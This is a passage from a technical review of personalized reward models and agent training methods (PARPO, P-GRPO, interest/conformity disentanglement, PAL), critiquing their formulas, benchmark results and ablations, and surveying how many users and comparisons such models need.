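where s is a standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The user's weight on feature k is proportional to e^(−W_k/τ), with τ controlling how strongly the nearest basis dominates. In the example, s_u is 0.45. If two bases have means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the squared distances are 0.16 and 2.56. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08.

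The user's uncertainty has no effect on these weights, because both bases have the same standard deviation and the second term cancels. If the standard deviations differ, greater uncertainty shifts weight toward the bases with larger ones. This does not necessarily move the user toward the average user, which is what Raj's method does for people with little data. Training could make those bases represent common tastes, but the formula does not require it.

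In the third step, the model computes a lead for the preferred response and reduces its confidence if the features disagree. Let Δ_k be the preferred response's lead on feature k. The overall lead L and its variance S are

L = Σ_k w_uk Δ_k, and S = Σ_k w_uk (Δ_k − L)².

The probability that the user prefers this response is approximately

σ( L / √(1 + πS/8) ).

If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the leads are 3 and −1, then L is 2 and S is 3. The probability is 79%, compared with 88% if both features gave the response a lead of 2. Lee and colleagues call the resulting loss variance-attenuated, because a large S weakens the effect of a comparison on training. The adjustment never changes the sign of L, so it can affect pairwise accuracy only by changing what the model learns.

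That indirect effect seems to be substantial, since going back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.6 points on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM. Lee and colleagues also use a mixture of the bases as the prior, and replacing it with the standard prior lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Replacing the product of Gaussians with a simple average lowered it by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

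### Are people with mixed tastes more uncertain?

Lee and colleagues say that a user's variance should reflect both how little data the user has supplied and how varied their preferences are. In their example, two PRISM participants have ten comparisons each. The model is more uncertain about the participant whose choices spread across five bases than about the one whose choices concentrate on two. They attribute this to the diversity of the first participant's preferences.

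The product of Gaussians does not support this explanation. The formula for v_u contains the variances of the individual comparisons but not their means, so every additional comparison lowers the variance, even one that contradicts all the others. In the earlier example, the two comparisons point in opposite directions and the combined variance is 0.2, but it would also be 0.2 if both had a mean of 1.

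If two people have supplied equally many comparisons, the model can be more uncertain about one of them only if the encoder gave larger variances to that person's comparisons. But the encoder processes each comparison separately, so it cannot detect whether a choice conflicts with the person's other choices. It may have learned that some kinds of comparison are less informative, and the first participant may have made more of them. Lee and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. The first participant's standard deviation of 0.56 after ten comparisons implies a typical variance of about 3.1 per comparison, compared with about 1.7 for another participant who had consistent tastes and made only three comparisons.

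Other ways of combining comparisons would give a higher variance when the comparisons conflict. An equal mixture of the two distributions in the example has a variance of 0.625 if their means are equal and 1.625 if their means are 1 and −1. The encoder in variational preference learning processes all of a user's comparisons together, so it could also learn to do this.

Having mixed tastes is also different from having unknown ones. If someone makes a hundred comparisons and turns out to like formal and casual answers equally, a good model should be confident that their weights are about equal. Variational Reward Factorization accounts for mixed tastes through S, which is zero if one feature has all the weight and tends to grow as the weight spreads out. With leads of 3 and −1, equal weights make S equal to 4, which lowers the probability from 73% to 65%. The model makes the same reduction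 whether the equal weights are well established or a guess.

Lee and colleagues sorted new PRISM users into three groups by their average standard deviation, and their model was the most accurate in every group. This is evidence that the model handles users whose preferences the encoder infers with less certainty, but the group with the highest average does not necessarily contain the people with the most varied tastes.

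There is better evidence that the model's predicted probabilities are realistic. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. On TL;DR, the gap was smaller than the pooled model's with 100 training comparisons per user (7.6 points versus 13.5), but slightly larger with 150 (12.2 versus 11.6). Because the comparison was with a pooled model, the improvement on PRISM may come from personalization rather than from the treatment of uncertainty.

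## Separating personal interest from conformity in a reward for AI agents

An AI agent works in many steps, such as checking a calendar, searching a shop and writing a reply, so its reward has to cover a whole run instead of one response. Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of planning a day in Tokyo, published such a reward in May 2026. It involves two separations:

- **Quality and personal fit.** When training the agent, they keep a reward for doing the task well apart from a reward for suiting the user.
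- **Interest and conformity.** Inside a reward model that contributes to the personal reward, they try to divide a user's past choices into interest, meaning what the user really likes, and conformity, the tendency to choose what is popular.

Only the division between quality and personal fit resembles the split between a shared quality signal and individual deviations, because the quality reward depends on the task and the run but not on the user. Interest is personal, and so is conformity, since some people follow the crowd more than others.

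### Two rewards and an anchor for each user

Zhang and colleagues' training method, PARPO, is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. In GRPO, the model attempts each prompt several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

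When each attempt has several rewards, developers often add the rewards before computing the advantage. *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, points out that different combinations of rewards can then produce identical advantages. Suppose the second of two attempts earns one more point for quality and the two tie on personal fit. The totals differ by 1, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the second attempt also earns one more point for personal fit, the totals differ by 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. Computing an advantage for each reward before adding them gives −1 and 1 in the first case, and −2 and 2 in the second.

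PARPO also computes two advantages, but it treats the personal one differently:

advantage = w_Q × (Q − average Q) / (standard deviation of Q) + w_P × (P − b) / s_u,

b = max(average P, m_u − γ s_u).

Q is an attempt's quality reward, P is its personal reward, and w_Q and w_P are fixed weights. The averages are over the group of attempts. The anchor consists of m_u, a running average of user u's personal rewards, and s_u, the corresponding standard deviation. Because quality and personal fit are separate rewards, they do not have to be inferred from a sum, which avoids the non-uniqueness of splits fitted to comparisons.

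The anchor sets a minimum standard for each user. Suppose a user's personal rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1, so the minimum is 0.5. Four attempts with personal rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 average 0.4, so b is 0.5 and their personal advantages are −2, −1, −1 and 0. GRPO would give the best of these poor attempts an advantage of 1.4 and reinforce it. If the four rewards were 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, their average would exceed the minimum and the anchor would affect only the scale.

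Zhang and colleagues justify the anchor by arguing that GRPO is unfair to users who are hard to please, because it compares the attempts for each user with an average over all users. But according to Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, all the attempts in a GRPO group share one prompt and one user's preference, so the group average is already specific to that user. The same should be true in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, where the prompt contains the user's profile.

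The mathematical argument for PARPO has other gaps. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in each method's advantages and conclude that PARPO's error is smaller when its limit is lower. But a lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. They also assume that the anchor is close to the user's average reward for the task at hand, but the anchor they use averages over both easy and hard tasks.

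A method that Wang and colleagues developed at Apple, P-GRPO, gives some independent support for keeping such records. It divides users into groups with similar preferences and compares each attempt with the past rewards of the user's group. If μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the current attempts, and μ_p and σ_p are those of the past rewards, then

P-GRPO advantage = (σ / σ_p) × GRPO advantage + (μ − μ_p) / σ_p.

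The last term is the same for every attempt at a prompt. It raises every attempt's advantage when the attempts beat the group's usual standard and lowers it when they fall short, whereas PARPO's anchor can only lower advantages.

In standard theory, subtracting the same amount from every attempt's reward doesn't change the average direction of training, only how noisy it is. The benefit of keeping group records may therefore come mostly from steadier training and from rescaling the rewards of different users. Wang and colleagues did find that P-GRPO learned faster than GRPO. When choosing which of four movies a user would watch next, a model trained with P-GRPO was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. Keeping separate records for ten groups also worked better than keeping one record for everybody.

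### Using popularity to separate interest from conformity

The idea of separating interest from conformity comes from recommender systems. In *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020) give the example of two people who buy the same best-selling bicycle. A sports lover chooses it for its tires and speed, and an office worker chooses it because it sells well. The purchase record is the same, but a system should treat the two buyers differently when recommending a second item.

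Their model adds two scores:

score of item i for user u = interest_ui + conformity_ui.

Every user has an interest vector and a conformity vector, and so does every item. Each of the two scores is the product of the user's vector and the item's vector of that kind. As Zheng and colleagues note, the sum alone has infinitely many solutions, so they use the popularity of the items as additional evidence. They assume that a more popular item has a higher conformity score. What a click reveals then depends on whether the user chose the more popular item:

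| The user clicked | Total score | Conformity | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more popular item | Higher for the clicked item | Higher for the clicked item | Unknown |
| The less popular item | Higher for the clicked item | Lower for the clicked item | Higher for the clicked item |

Suppose a user clicks an obscure film and passes over a hit whose conformity score is 2 points higher. The obscure film can have the higher total only if its interest score is more than 2 points above the hit's. If the user had clicked the hit, its conformity score alone could have explained the choice.

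Zheng and colleagues train each kind of vector on the comparisons that are informative about it. They minimize

Loss = click loss + α × (interest loss + conformity loss) + β × discrepancy loss.

The click loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the total scores, over all comparisons. The interest loss has the same form but uses only the interest scores, and only comparisons in which the user clicked the less popular item. The conformity loss uses all comparisons and trains the conformity scores to favor the more popular item, whichever one the user clicked. The discrepancy loss pushes the two sets of vectors apart. The weights are small; α starts at 0.1 and β at 0.01.

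They also choose which unclicked items to compare with each clicked one. Early in training, the two items must differ greatly in popularity, because the assumption about conformity is most likely to be true for such pairs. The required difference and α both shrink by a tenth after each pass through the data.

Using popularity to pick the unclicked items was essential to the new model's performance. In a test on MovieLens, the model placed 16.3% of a user's held-out favorites among its top 20 recommendations, compared with 14.1% for the best existing method. When Zheng and colleagues picked the unclicked items at random instead, the figure fell to 12.7%, about the same as the 12.9% for the basic recommender they had started from. The test set contained relatively more obscure films than the training data, so models that did not rely on popularity had an advantage.

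They also checked what each kind of vector had learned. Recommendations based on conformity alone overlapped by about half with a list of the most popular films, while those based on interest alone hardly overlapped with it.

This is good evidence that the model separates choices associated with popularity from other choices. It is weaker evidence that the popular choices were due to conformity, since a film can also be popular because it is good. *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023), which builds on this work, lists quality among the causes of a click but models only interest and conformity. If many people independently choose a film for its quality, the model will tend to count that quality as conformity, and could therefore put part of a shared quality signal into the component meant for herd behavior.

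### Stage one: telling users apart

Zhang and colleagues train their reward model in two stages, neither of which teaches it a general standard of quality. In the first stage, the model learns to represent user profiles. The researchers divide each profile into several parts, called views, and use a language model to turn each view into a vector. A small network gives the views weights that sum to 1 and combines them into one profile vector.

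The first stage minimizes

− sum over users of log [ e^(sim(u, u⁺)/τ) / Σ_v e^(sim(u, v)/τ) ] + λ × reconstruction error.

The first term compares user u's profile vector with u⁺, a matching vector for the same user, and with the vectors of other users v. It is low when sim, the similarity between two vectors, is much higher for the match than for the others. The second term is low when every view can be reconstructed from the profile vector, which stops the model from discarding information.

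This stage uses no record of what anyone chose, so it learns to distinguish users without learning what they prefer. The profile vector also doesn't appear in the second stage's losses or in the final score formula, though it may supply starting values for the second stage's user vectors.

### Stage two: two branches for each user

The second stage uses collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will choose from the choices of people with similar histories. Zhang and colleagues build a network that links each user to the items they have interacted with. They repeatedly replace each user's and item's vector with a weighted average of its neighbors' vectors, then average the results over all rounds. Users who chose many of the same items end up with similar vectors.

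Two small networks then turn each user's vector into an interest vector, u_int, and a conformity vector, u_conf. The model combines them with weights that can differ between users. The main loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, which trains the combined vector to give a higher score to an item the user chose than to another item.

Each branch also has its own loss. For the interest branch it is the average of

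−log(ω + ε) − u_int · i⁺/τ + log Σ_j e^(u_int · i_j/τ), with ω = e^(1 − p).

Here i⁺ is the vector of the item the user chose, the sum runs over the items in the comparison, ε is a tiny constant, and p is the chosen item's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1. The conformity branch uses the same loss, but with ω = e^p and with u_conf in place of u_int. Unpopular choices are meant to count more in the interest branch and popular ones more in the conformity branch.

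The remaining losses have these roles:

- **Orthogonality.** The average of the squared cosine between u_int and u_conf, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles.
- **User contrast.** A loss that is low when the combined vectors of different users are dissimilar.
- **Alignment.** A loss that teaches another network to turn the text of an item into a vector close to the item's own.
- **Size.** A small penalty on long vectors.

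The user contrast loss has a weight of 3.0, compared with 0.5 for alignment, 0.2 each for interest and conformity, and 0.1 for orthogonality. This heavy weight on user contrast is questionable. Each user's vector has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so training can lower this loss only by pushing different users' vectors apart, even when those users have the same tastes. Other designs in this field usually let similar users share what the model has learned.

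An agent's action is usually not one of the known items, so the model finds the items whose text is most similar to the action's and averages their vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. If two items have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model then averages this result with a vector computed directly from the action's text. The reward is the cosine between the resulting vector and the user's combined vector, so an action scores well if it resembles things that the user, or people like the user, chose before.

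### Why popularity has no effect in the printed losses

The popularity weight ω appears only in the term −log(ω + ε). Ignoring ε, this term equals p − 1 in the interest loss and −p in the conformity loss, where p is the item's popularity. Training cannot change an item's popularity, so the term adds a constant to the loss and has no gradient. For a chosen item with a popularity of 0.2, it lowers the interest loss by 0.8 and the conformity loss by 0.2 without changing how any vector is updated.

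Without the constants, both branches have the same objective, which is to score the items the user chose higher than the others. Popularity would affect training only if ω multiplied the rest of the loss instead. The most popular items would then count 2.7 times as much as the least popular in the conformity branch, and the reverse in the interest branch. This would still separate interest from conformity less than Zheng and colleagues' method does. Their interest loss excludes every comparison in which the user chose the more popular item, and their items have separate vectors for interest and conformity. In Zhang and colleagues' model, both branches use all the choices and the same item vectors.

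In the printed formulas, the orthogonality penalty keeps the branches apart, but it contains no information about popularity. Suppose a user's two vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is zero. An item with the vector (0.71, 0.71) gets a score of 0.71 from both. The branches can therefore be orthogonal and still agree about items that lie between them. They could also divide the user's choices by something other than interest and conformity, such as genre, with comedies in one branch and dramas in the other.

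The formulas also do not determine which branch represents personal interest and which represents conformity. If the two networks have the same architecture, swapping their parameters, along with the weights that combine them, changes no gradient. Random differences at the start of training would then decide which network ended up closer to popular taste.

Zhang and colleagues say the formulas match their implementation, and they provide code in their supplementary materials. If the code multiplies the loss by ω, the branches have different objectives and the mistake is only in the paper. Zhang and colleagues' experiments measure the agent's performance, which can improve whether or not the branches represent interest and conformity. Comparing the items each branch ranks highest with a list of the most popular items, as Zheng and colleagues did, would directly check what the branches represent.

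### Results on three benchmarks

*Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the main benchmark, ETAPP. It tests whether an assistant can use tools such as a calendar, email, a shop and a health monitor in ways that suit a particular user. A language model wrote profiles of 16 fictional users, and the researchers wrote 50 instructions by hand. Pairing each profile with each instruction gives 800 test cases.

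A language model gives each run three scores from 0 to 5, for whether the assistant completed the task properly (procedure), took the user's preferences into account (personalization), and offered useful help beyond the request (proactivity). The researchers wrote key points for each instruction to guide the scoring. With the key points, GPT-4o's proactivity scores were within one point of human scores in 89.6% of 96 runs, compared with about half without them. The average difference between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was almost zero, but the two could differ by nearly two points on a single run.

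Zhang and colleagues added a harder version, ETAPP-Hard, whose tasks require tools from three to five categories. They also used SJAgent, an environment built from merchant data on the Chinese wholesale platform 1688. In SJAgent, an agent advises merchants on which products to sell, and a language model rates the agent's reports on five criteria. The overall score in all three benchmarks is the share of possible points earned, from 0 to 1.

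The table compares the full system with GRPO and SkillRL. SkillRL, an earlier method in which agents build up reusable skills, is the strongest baseline overall. All three methods train Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and model size | GRPO | SkillRL | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP, 4B | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| ETAPP, 8B | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| ETAPP-Hard, 4B | 0.631 | 0.701 | 0.728 |
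| ETAPP-Hard, 8B | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.798 |
| SJAgent, 4B | 0.659 | 0.763 | 0.811 |
| SJAgent, 8B | 0.725 | 0.793 | 0.827 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the advantage over SkillRL is statistically significant. On ETAPP, the full system also beat GPT-4o (0.492) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.713), two larger commercial models that are now old and had no special training for the task.

On SJAgent, little of the gain comes from personalization. With the 4B model, the full system scored 2.90 out of 4 for matching the merchant's profile, compared with 2.85 for SkillRL. That difference accounts for about 4% of the total gain. Most of the rest comes from better evidence, business reasoning and market analysis. GPT-4o scored much higher for matching the profile, at 3.89, but lost more than two points for unsupported factual claims.

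The results on ETAPP-Hard do not show how the system would treat a new user, because almost every test instance is a new combination of a persona and a task that both appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 200 tasks, combined each with the same 16 personas, shuffled the resulting 3,200 instances and set aside 320 for testing. On average, the training data has 180 instances for each persona and includes each task with 14 of the 16 personas.

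Hao and colleagues held out users and instructions separately when they fine-tuned a small model on 200 examples. Its personalization score rose from 3.28 to 3.75 for new users with familiar instructions, but only from 2.97 to 3.28 for familiar users with new instructions. Generalizing to new tasks seems to have been harder than generalizing to new users, and ETAPP-Hard's split includes hardly any new tasks.

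ETAPP-Hard may also mismeasure personalization. The language model wrote each task for one persona, using that persona's profile and data, and wrote the key points for scoring at the same time. Zhang and colleagues then reused the task for the other 15 personas, but they don't mention rewriting the key points. If they kept the originals, the judge would often check whether an answer for one user reflected another user's preferences.

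### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and retested the 4B model on ETAPP to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the main results.

| Version | Personalization | Proactivity | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.23 | 3.48 | 3.84 | 0.771 |
| No skill memory | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 0.701 |
| GRPO instead of PARPO | 3.93 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 0.723 |
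| Separate rewards but no anchor | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.60 | 0.725 |
| No quality reward | 3.77 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 0.720 |
| No personal reward | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.73 | 0.721 |
| No neural reward model | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.760 |
| No interest branch | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.719 |
| No conformity branch | 3.72 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 0.721 |

Skill memory made the largest difference. Separating quality from personal fit added only 0.002 over GRPO, and including the anchor added another 0.046. The anchor's large effect is surprising because the anchor should leave the average direction of training mostly unchanged. The effect does not seem to depend on the rest of the system, since PARPO still scored higher than GRPO and two other GRPO variants in separate experiments without the skill memory or the neural reward model.

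The neural reward model is the two-stage model with the interest and conformity branches. Removing it lowered the overall score by only 0.010, and the proactivity and procedure scores rose slightly. Removing just one branch lowered the overall score about five times as much. The paper reports a drop of 0.059 for the interest branch and 0.049 for the conformity branch, but the scores in the interest row give a drop of 0.052.

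Oddly, removing one branch of the neural model hurt performance more than removing the whole model. One possible explanation is that a model with a missing branch gives the agent a misleading reward, which is worse than no neural reward. Removing the entire personal reward lowered performance by 0.050, so most of its value must come from something other than the neural model, probably the benchmark's own personalization score. The agent can still learn from that score when the neural model is removed, but a misleading neural reward may interfere. The versions with one branch did about as badly as the version with no personal reward, which fits this explanation.

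The effect of removing a branch also depends on how the researchers removed it. If both branches have the same objective, as the printed loss functions imply, a model retrained with only one should perform nearly as well. A large drop in performance would be more likely if they deleted a branch from a model that had already learned to combine two, or if the code, unlike the formulas, gives the branches different objectives. Interchangeable branches would explain why removing either one causes a nearly equal drop, but two useful and distinct branches could also produce that result.

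Chance could explain the small effect of removing the whole neural model. The full system's three scores are all multiples of 1/64 to the precision given, so they are probably averages over 64 runs. If so, the full system earned 740 of 960 possible points and the version without the neural model earned 730. If the points for a single run typically vary by 2, chance would move such a total by about 16. Removing a branch changed the total by about 50 points, which is harder to attribute to chance in the scoring, but repeated training runs might also differ.

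These experiments therefore give little support to the claim that separating interest from conformity improves the agent. A more informative test would replace the two branches with a single branch as large as both combined and retrain the model several times. If the two-branch model still did better, a second test could check whether shuffling the popularity figures removed its advantage.

### Fifteen experts and twenty tasks

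Zhang and colleagues use a language model's scores both to train the agent and to test it, so the agent could learn to get higher scores without becoming more helpful. To check the results against human judgment, they took 20 ETAPP tasks with detailed information about the user and collected answers from their own system, SkillRL, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fifteen human experts and four language models rated the answers for relevance to the question, relevance to the user and readability, without being told which system had written each one.

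The new system had the highest average rating from the human experts and from each of the four language models. Its lead was largest for relevance to the user, which suggests that the improvement isn't just better writing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small. They say they chose tasks with rich user-specific contexts, but they also call the tasks a random sample. If they picked tasks with unusually detailed profiles, the results may favor a personalized system.

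The experts rated answers for fictional users, so they could judge whether an answer matched a profile but not whether the person would have liked it. The published example also suggests that some of the differences have little to do with taste. A fictional blogger named Jordan asks for cheaper alternatives to the items in her shopping cart. The new system lists products with prices and possible savings and relates them to her home office and travel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replies that it has not seen the cart and asks what is in it, while SkillRL reports that its product search failed. An expert could prefer the new system's answer simply because that system used its tools successfully.

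The study also compared complete systems, with the skill memory, the anchor and the reward model in place. This comparison supports the claim that the full system produces more relevant answers for a described user, but it can't show how much each part contributes.

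## How many people and how many comparisons the separation needs

Preference datasets differ greatly in how many people they include and how many comparisons each person makes. Reddit TL;DR has thousands of judgments from each of 40 workers, while PRISM has only a few from each of 1,500 people. Three lines of theory bear on which design is better, and their recommendations seem at first to conflict. One supports asking as many people as possible a single question each. The other two require several answers from every person, and one of these includes a proof that if each person gives too few answers, even data from infinitely many people reveals nothing about what they have in common. Below, N is the number of people and n is the number of comparisons from each.

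### Many raters, one question each

Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. They rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1 / 3N) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g N (V_within / n + V_between) ) ], with g = log(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies across a single user's comparisons, averaged over users. V_between is the variance of the users' average losses. If a pooled model has an average loss of 0.1 for half of the users and 0.3 for the other half, each user's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.2, so V_between is 0.01. A personalized model that predicted everyone equally well would have a V_between of zero, however much people disagreed.

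One rater's average over n comparisons has a variance of V_within / n + V_between, and averaging over N raters divides this by N. More answers from the same raters shrink only the V_within term. This gives a more precise estimate of how well the model predicts those people, who may not resemble the rest of the population. With a fixed number of raters, the variance therefore can't fall below V_between / N, however many questions each rater answers.

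The same variance shows how to spend a fixed budget of T = nN comparisons. It equals

(V_within + n V_between) / T,

which is lowest when n = 1. If V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the limits are as follows:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

A thousand people who answer one question each give a tighter limit than a hundred people who each answer an unlimited number. The calculation ignores the cost of recruiting people, and Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that having many raters with only a few examples each may not be feasible.

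### Counting the unknown numbers

The second result comes from work on recommendations. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, consider a table of scores with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a movie. They assume that the table has rank r, which means that r features per item and r weights per user reproduce every score, as in a reward-feature model. With I items, the table then depends on r(N + I) numbers instead of N × I. That is

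r (1 + I/N)

numbers per user. Up to constant factors, Park and colleagues prove that at least this many comparisons per user are necessary in the worst case, and that log²(N + I) times as many are enough.

For rank 5, 1,000 users and 200 items, the formula gives 5 × 1.2 = 6 comparisons per user. Five are for estimating the user's own weights, and the sixth is the user's share of the comparisons needed to learn the items' features. With 10,000 users, that share would fall to 0.1, but each user would still have to supply the other five.

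The logarithmic factor is about 50 here, which raises the number of comparisons that the theorem guarantees to be enough from 6 to about 300, though the unspecified constants could change both figures. Park and colleagues say that modeling each user in isolation needs r × I × log I comparisons, or about 5,300. The factor r looks unnecessary for a single user, because a table with one row has rank at most 1. Without it, the figure is about 1,060, still well above 300.

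The result doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because nearly every response is a new item. If each comparison involves two responses that nobody else has judged, a user with n comparisons adds 2n items to the table. The requirement becomes n ≥ r(1 + 2n), which no n can satisfy. Reward-feature models avoid this by computing features from the text, so the number of comparisons needed to learn the shared features depends on the size of the network that computes them, not on the number of responses.

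With five features built from 4,096 numbers, LoRe has 5 × (1 + 4,096/1,000) = 25.5 unknown numbers for each of its 1,000 users, and each user supplied 45 comparisons. The same rough count for all 1,500 participants in PRISM gives 7.5 unknown numbers per user with two features and 11.2 with three. Those participants supplied only about nine comparisons each, which may explain why Cai and colleagues gained nothing noticeable from using more than two features.

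### Ideal points and PAL

In a reward-feature model, someone who likes longer answers always likes an even longer one better, other things being equal. Ideal-point models, which go back to work by Clyde Coombs in 1950, allow for a favorite length. Each response is a point x in a space with d dimensions, user u has an ideal point p_u in the same space, and the user prefers whichever response is closer. The squared distance is

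(x − p_u)ᵀ M (x − p_u),

where the matrix M, called the metric, sets how much each kind of difference matters. All users share M.

Suppose the dimensions are length and formality, and a user's ideal point is (0, 0). With ordinary distance, a response at (1.5, 0) has a squared distance of 2.25 from that point and one at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 1, so the user prefers the second. If squared differences in formality count four times as much, the second response's squared distance rises to 4 and the user prefers the first.

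If we take the score to be minus the squared distance and multiply it out, it becomes

− xᵀMx + 2 p_uᵀMx + a constant for each user.

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second is an individual deviation. As with the other designs, the split is not unique, because measuring positions from a different origin changes both terms. If the origin is the average of the users' ideal points, the deviations average to zero and the common term is higher for responses closer to that average.

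*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model on this idea, but requires each user's ideal point to be a weighted average of K learned prototype points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A neural network f maps responses and ideal points into a space where ordinary distance applies. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights of all seen users together. For a new user, PAL fits only the K weights, and before it has any comparisons from that user, it can use the average weights of the seen users.

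In a second version, the ideal depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function g_k that turns prompt x into a direction, and the score of response y is

f(y) · Σ_k w_uk g_k(x) = Σ_k w_uk (f(y) · g_k(x)).

This is a reward-feature model with LoRe's restriction on the weights. The first version is also one if f is linear, and its features are the closeness to each prototype. Suppose two prototypes lie at 0 and 10 on a scale of length, and a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 3. Using squared distance, a response at 2 beats one at 6 by 9 − 1 = 8. It leads by 32 when measured from the first prototype and trails by 48 when measured from the second, and the weighted sum, 0.7 × 32 − 0.3 × 48, is also 8. PAL has the same limitation as LoRe, because it cannot represent a new user whose ideal point lies outside the region that the prototypes span, such as someone whose ideal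 length is 12. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Learning the shared metric

*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) presents a method for learning one person's ideal point and metric together. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to many users who share a metric and works out how much data is needed. It starts with an idealized case in which each comparison reveals the exact difference between two squared distances.

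The metric contains d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point contains d. To determine them all, Canal and colleagues show that the data must include at least

- d comparisons from every user
- d(d + 1)/2 + dN comparisons in total
- d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 different items.

With 10 dimensions and 100 users, the minimum is 1,055 comparisons, or about 10.6 per user, and 66 items. A single user would need at least 65 comparisons. Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee success, because some comparisons may be redundant, but Canal and colleagues construct sets of pairs that succeed with exactly the minimum. For noisy two-way choices with d dimensions and N users, they find that good predictions take on the order of d + d²/N comparisons per user, ignoring logarithmic factors.

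They also tested the idea on real people, using a dataset in which 48 respondents judged every pair of 37 colors. A learned metric predicted choices much better than ordinary distance did. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, a shared metric did slightly better than personal metrics, but with many more, the personal metrics seemed to do better. The color space has only three dimensions, so a personal metric takes unusually few comparisons to learn, but the result also suggests that people do not share exactly the same metric.

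Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each user makes d comparisons or fewer and the items are in general position, the data provide no information about the metric, even with infinitely many users. General position means, roughly, that the differences between the items in any d pairs point in independent directions unless some of the pairs form a loop. Almost every finite set of points meets this condition.

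The one-dimensional case shows why. The metric is a single number M, which sets how strongly distance matters. Suppose M is 1 and a user with an ideal point of 0 compares responses at 0 and 1. The squared distances are 0 and 1, so the difference is 1. If M were 2 and the ideal point were 0.25, the squared distances would be 0.125 and 1.125, and the difference would still be 1. Any other positive M also gives a difference of 1 with a suitable ideal point. Each additional user adds a comparison but also another unknown ideal point, so adding users doesn't remove the ambiguity.

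A second comparison from the same user shows which explanation is right. For responses at 1 and 3, the difference is 8 under the first explanation and 14 under the second. In d dimensions, a user's first d comparisons give d equations, and the d unknown coordinates of the user's ideal point can satisfy them whatever the metric is. Testing the metric therefore takes at least d + 1 comparisons from the same user. Two-way choices contain less information than exact differences, so d of them per user can't determine the metric either.

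Wang and colleagues get around their own result by assuming that the items are not in general position and that many of them lie in subspaces, such as lines or planes, with only r dimensions each. Within such a subspace, only r numbers describing the user's ideal point affect the choices, so r + 1 comparisons per user can be enough. The method learns the metric within each subspace from a different group of users, then combines the results.

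Each subspace must contain a sufficiently varied set of items, and the subspaces together must cover every part of the metric. In 10 dimensions, this takes at least 55 subspaces if each is a line. In simulations with 80 lines and noisy two-way choices, two comparisons per user recovered the metric well when there were enough users. The method tolerated items slightly off the lines, but it can fail when items are further away.

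It is unclear whether ordinary chatbot responses have this structure. Developers could try to create it by rewriting responses so that the versions differ only in, say, length or tone.

PAL restricts the users instead of the items. According to Chen and colleagues, on the order of K comparisons per seen user are enough for good predictions once the number of users is at least of order d². For unseen users, they prove that the excess loss is at most on the order of

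√((d² + dK²)/N) + √(K/n),

where n is also the number of comparisons from the new user. As in Barreto and colleagues' result, part of the limit shrinks only with more training users. For existing datasets, however, the guarantee can be empty. With 100 dimensions, five prototypes and 1,500 users, the first term is about 2.9, although the loss in this theorem can't exceed 1.

### Why the results do not conflict

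Barreto and colleagues' limit concerns the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the population, while the impossibility result concerns whether the data can identify the structure that users share. In the one-dimensional example, the two explanations fit the first comparison equally well, so we could not tell from a small gap which one is correct.

Prediction can also succeed when recovery fails. Both explanations correctly predict that the user prefers the response at 1 to the one at 3. But a wrong metric can still lead to wrong predictions, because the two explanations predict different preferences between responses at −0.2 and 0.5.

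The limit above also applies only to a model chosen before seeing the data. Training instead picks the model that fits the data best, which may do so by luck. For this case, Barreto and colleagues prove another limit that replaces g with log(2C/δ), where C is the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could have picked. As a rule of thumb, log C grows in proportion to the number of trainable parameters.

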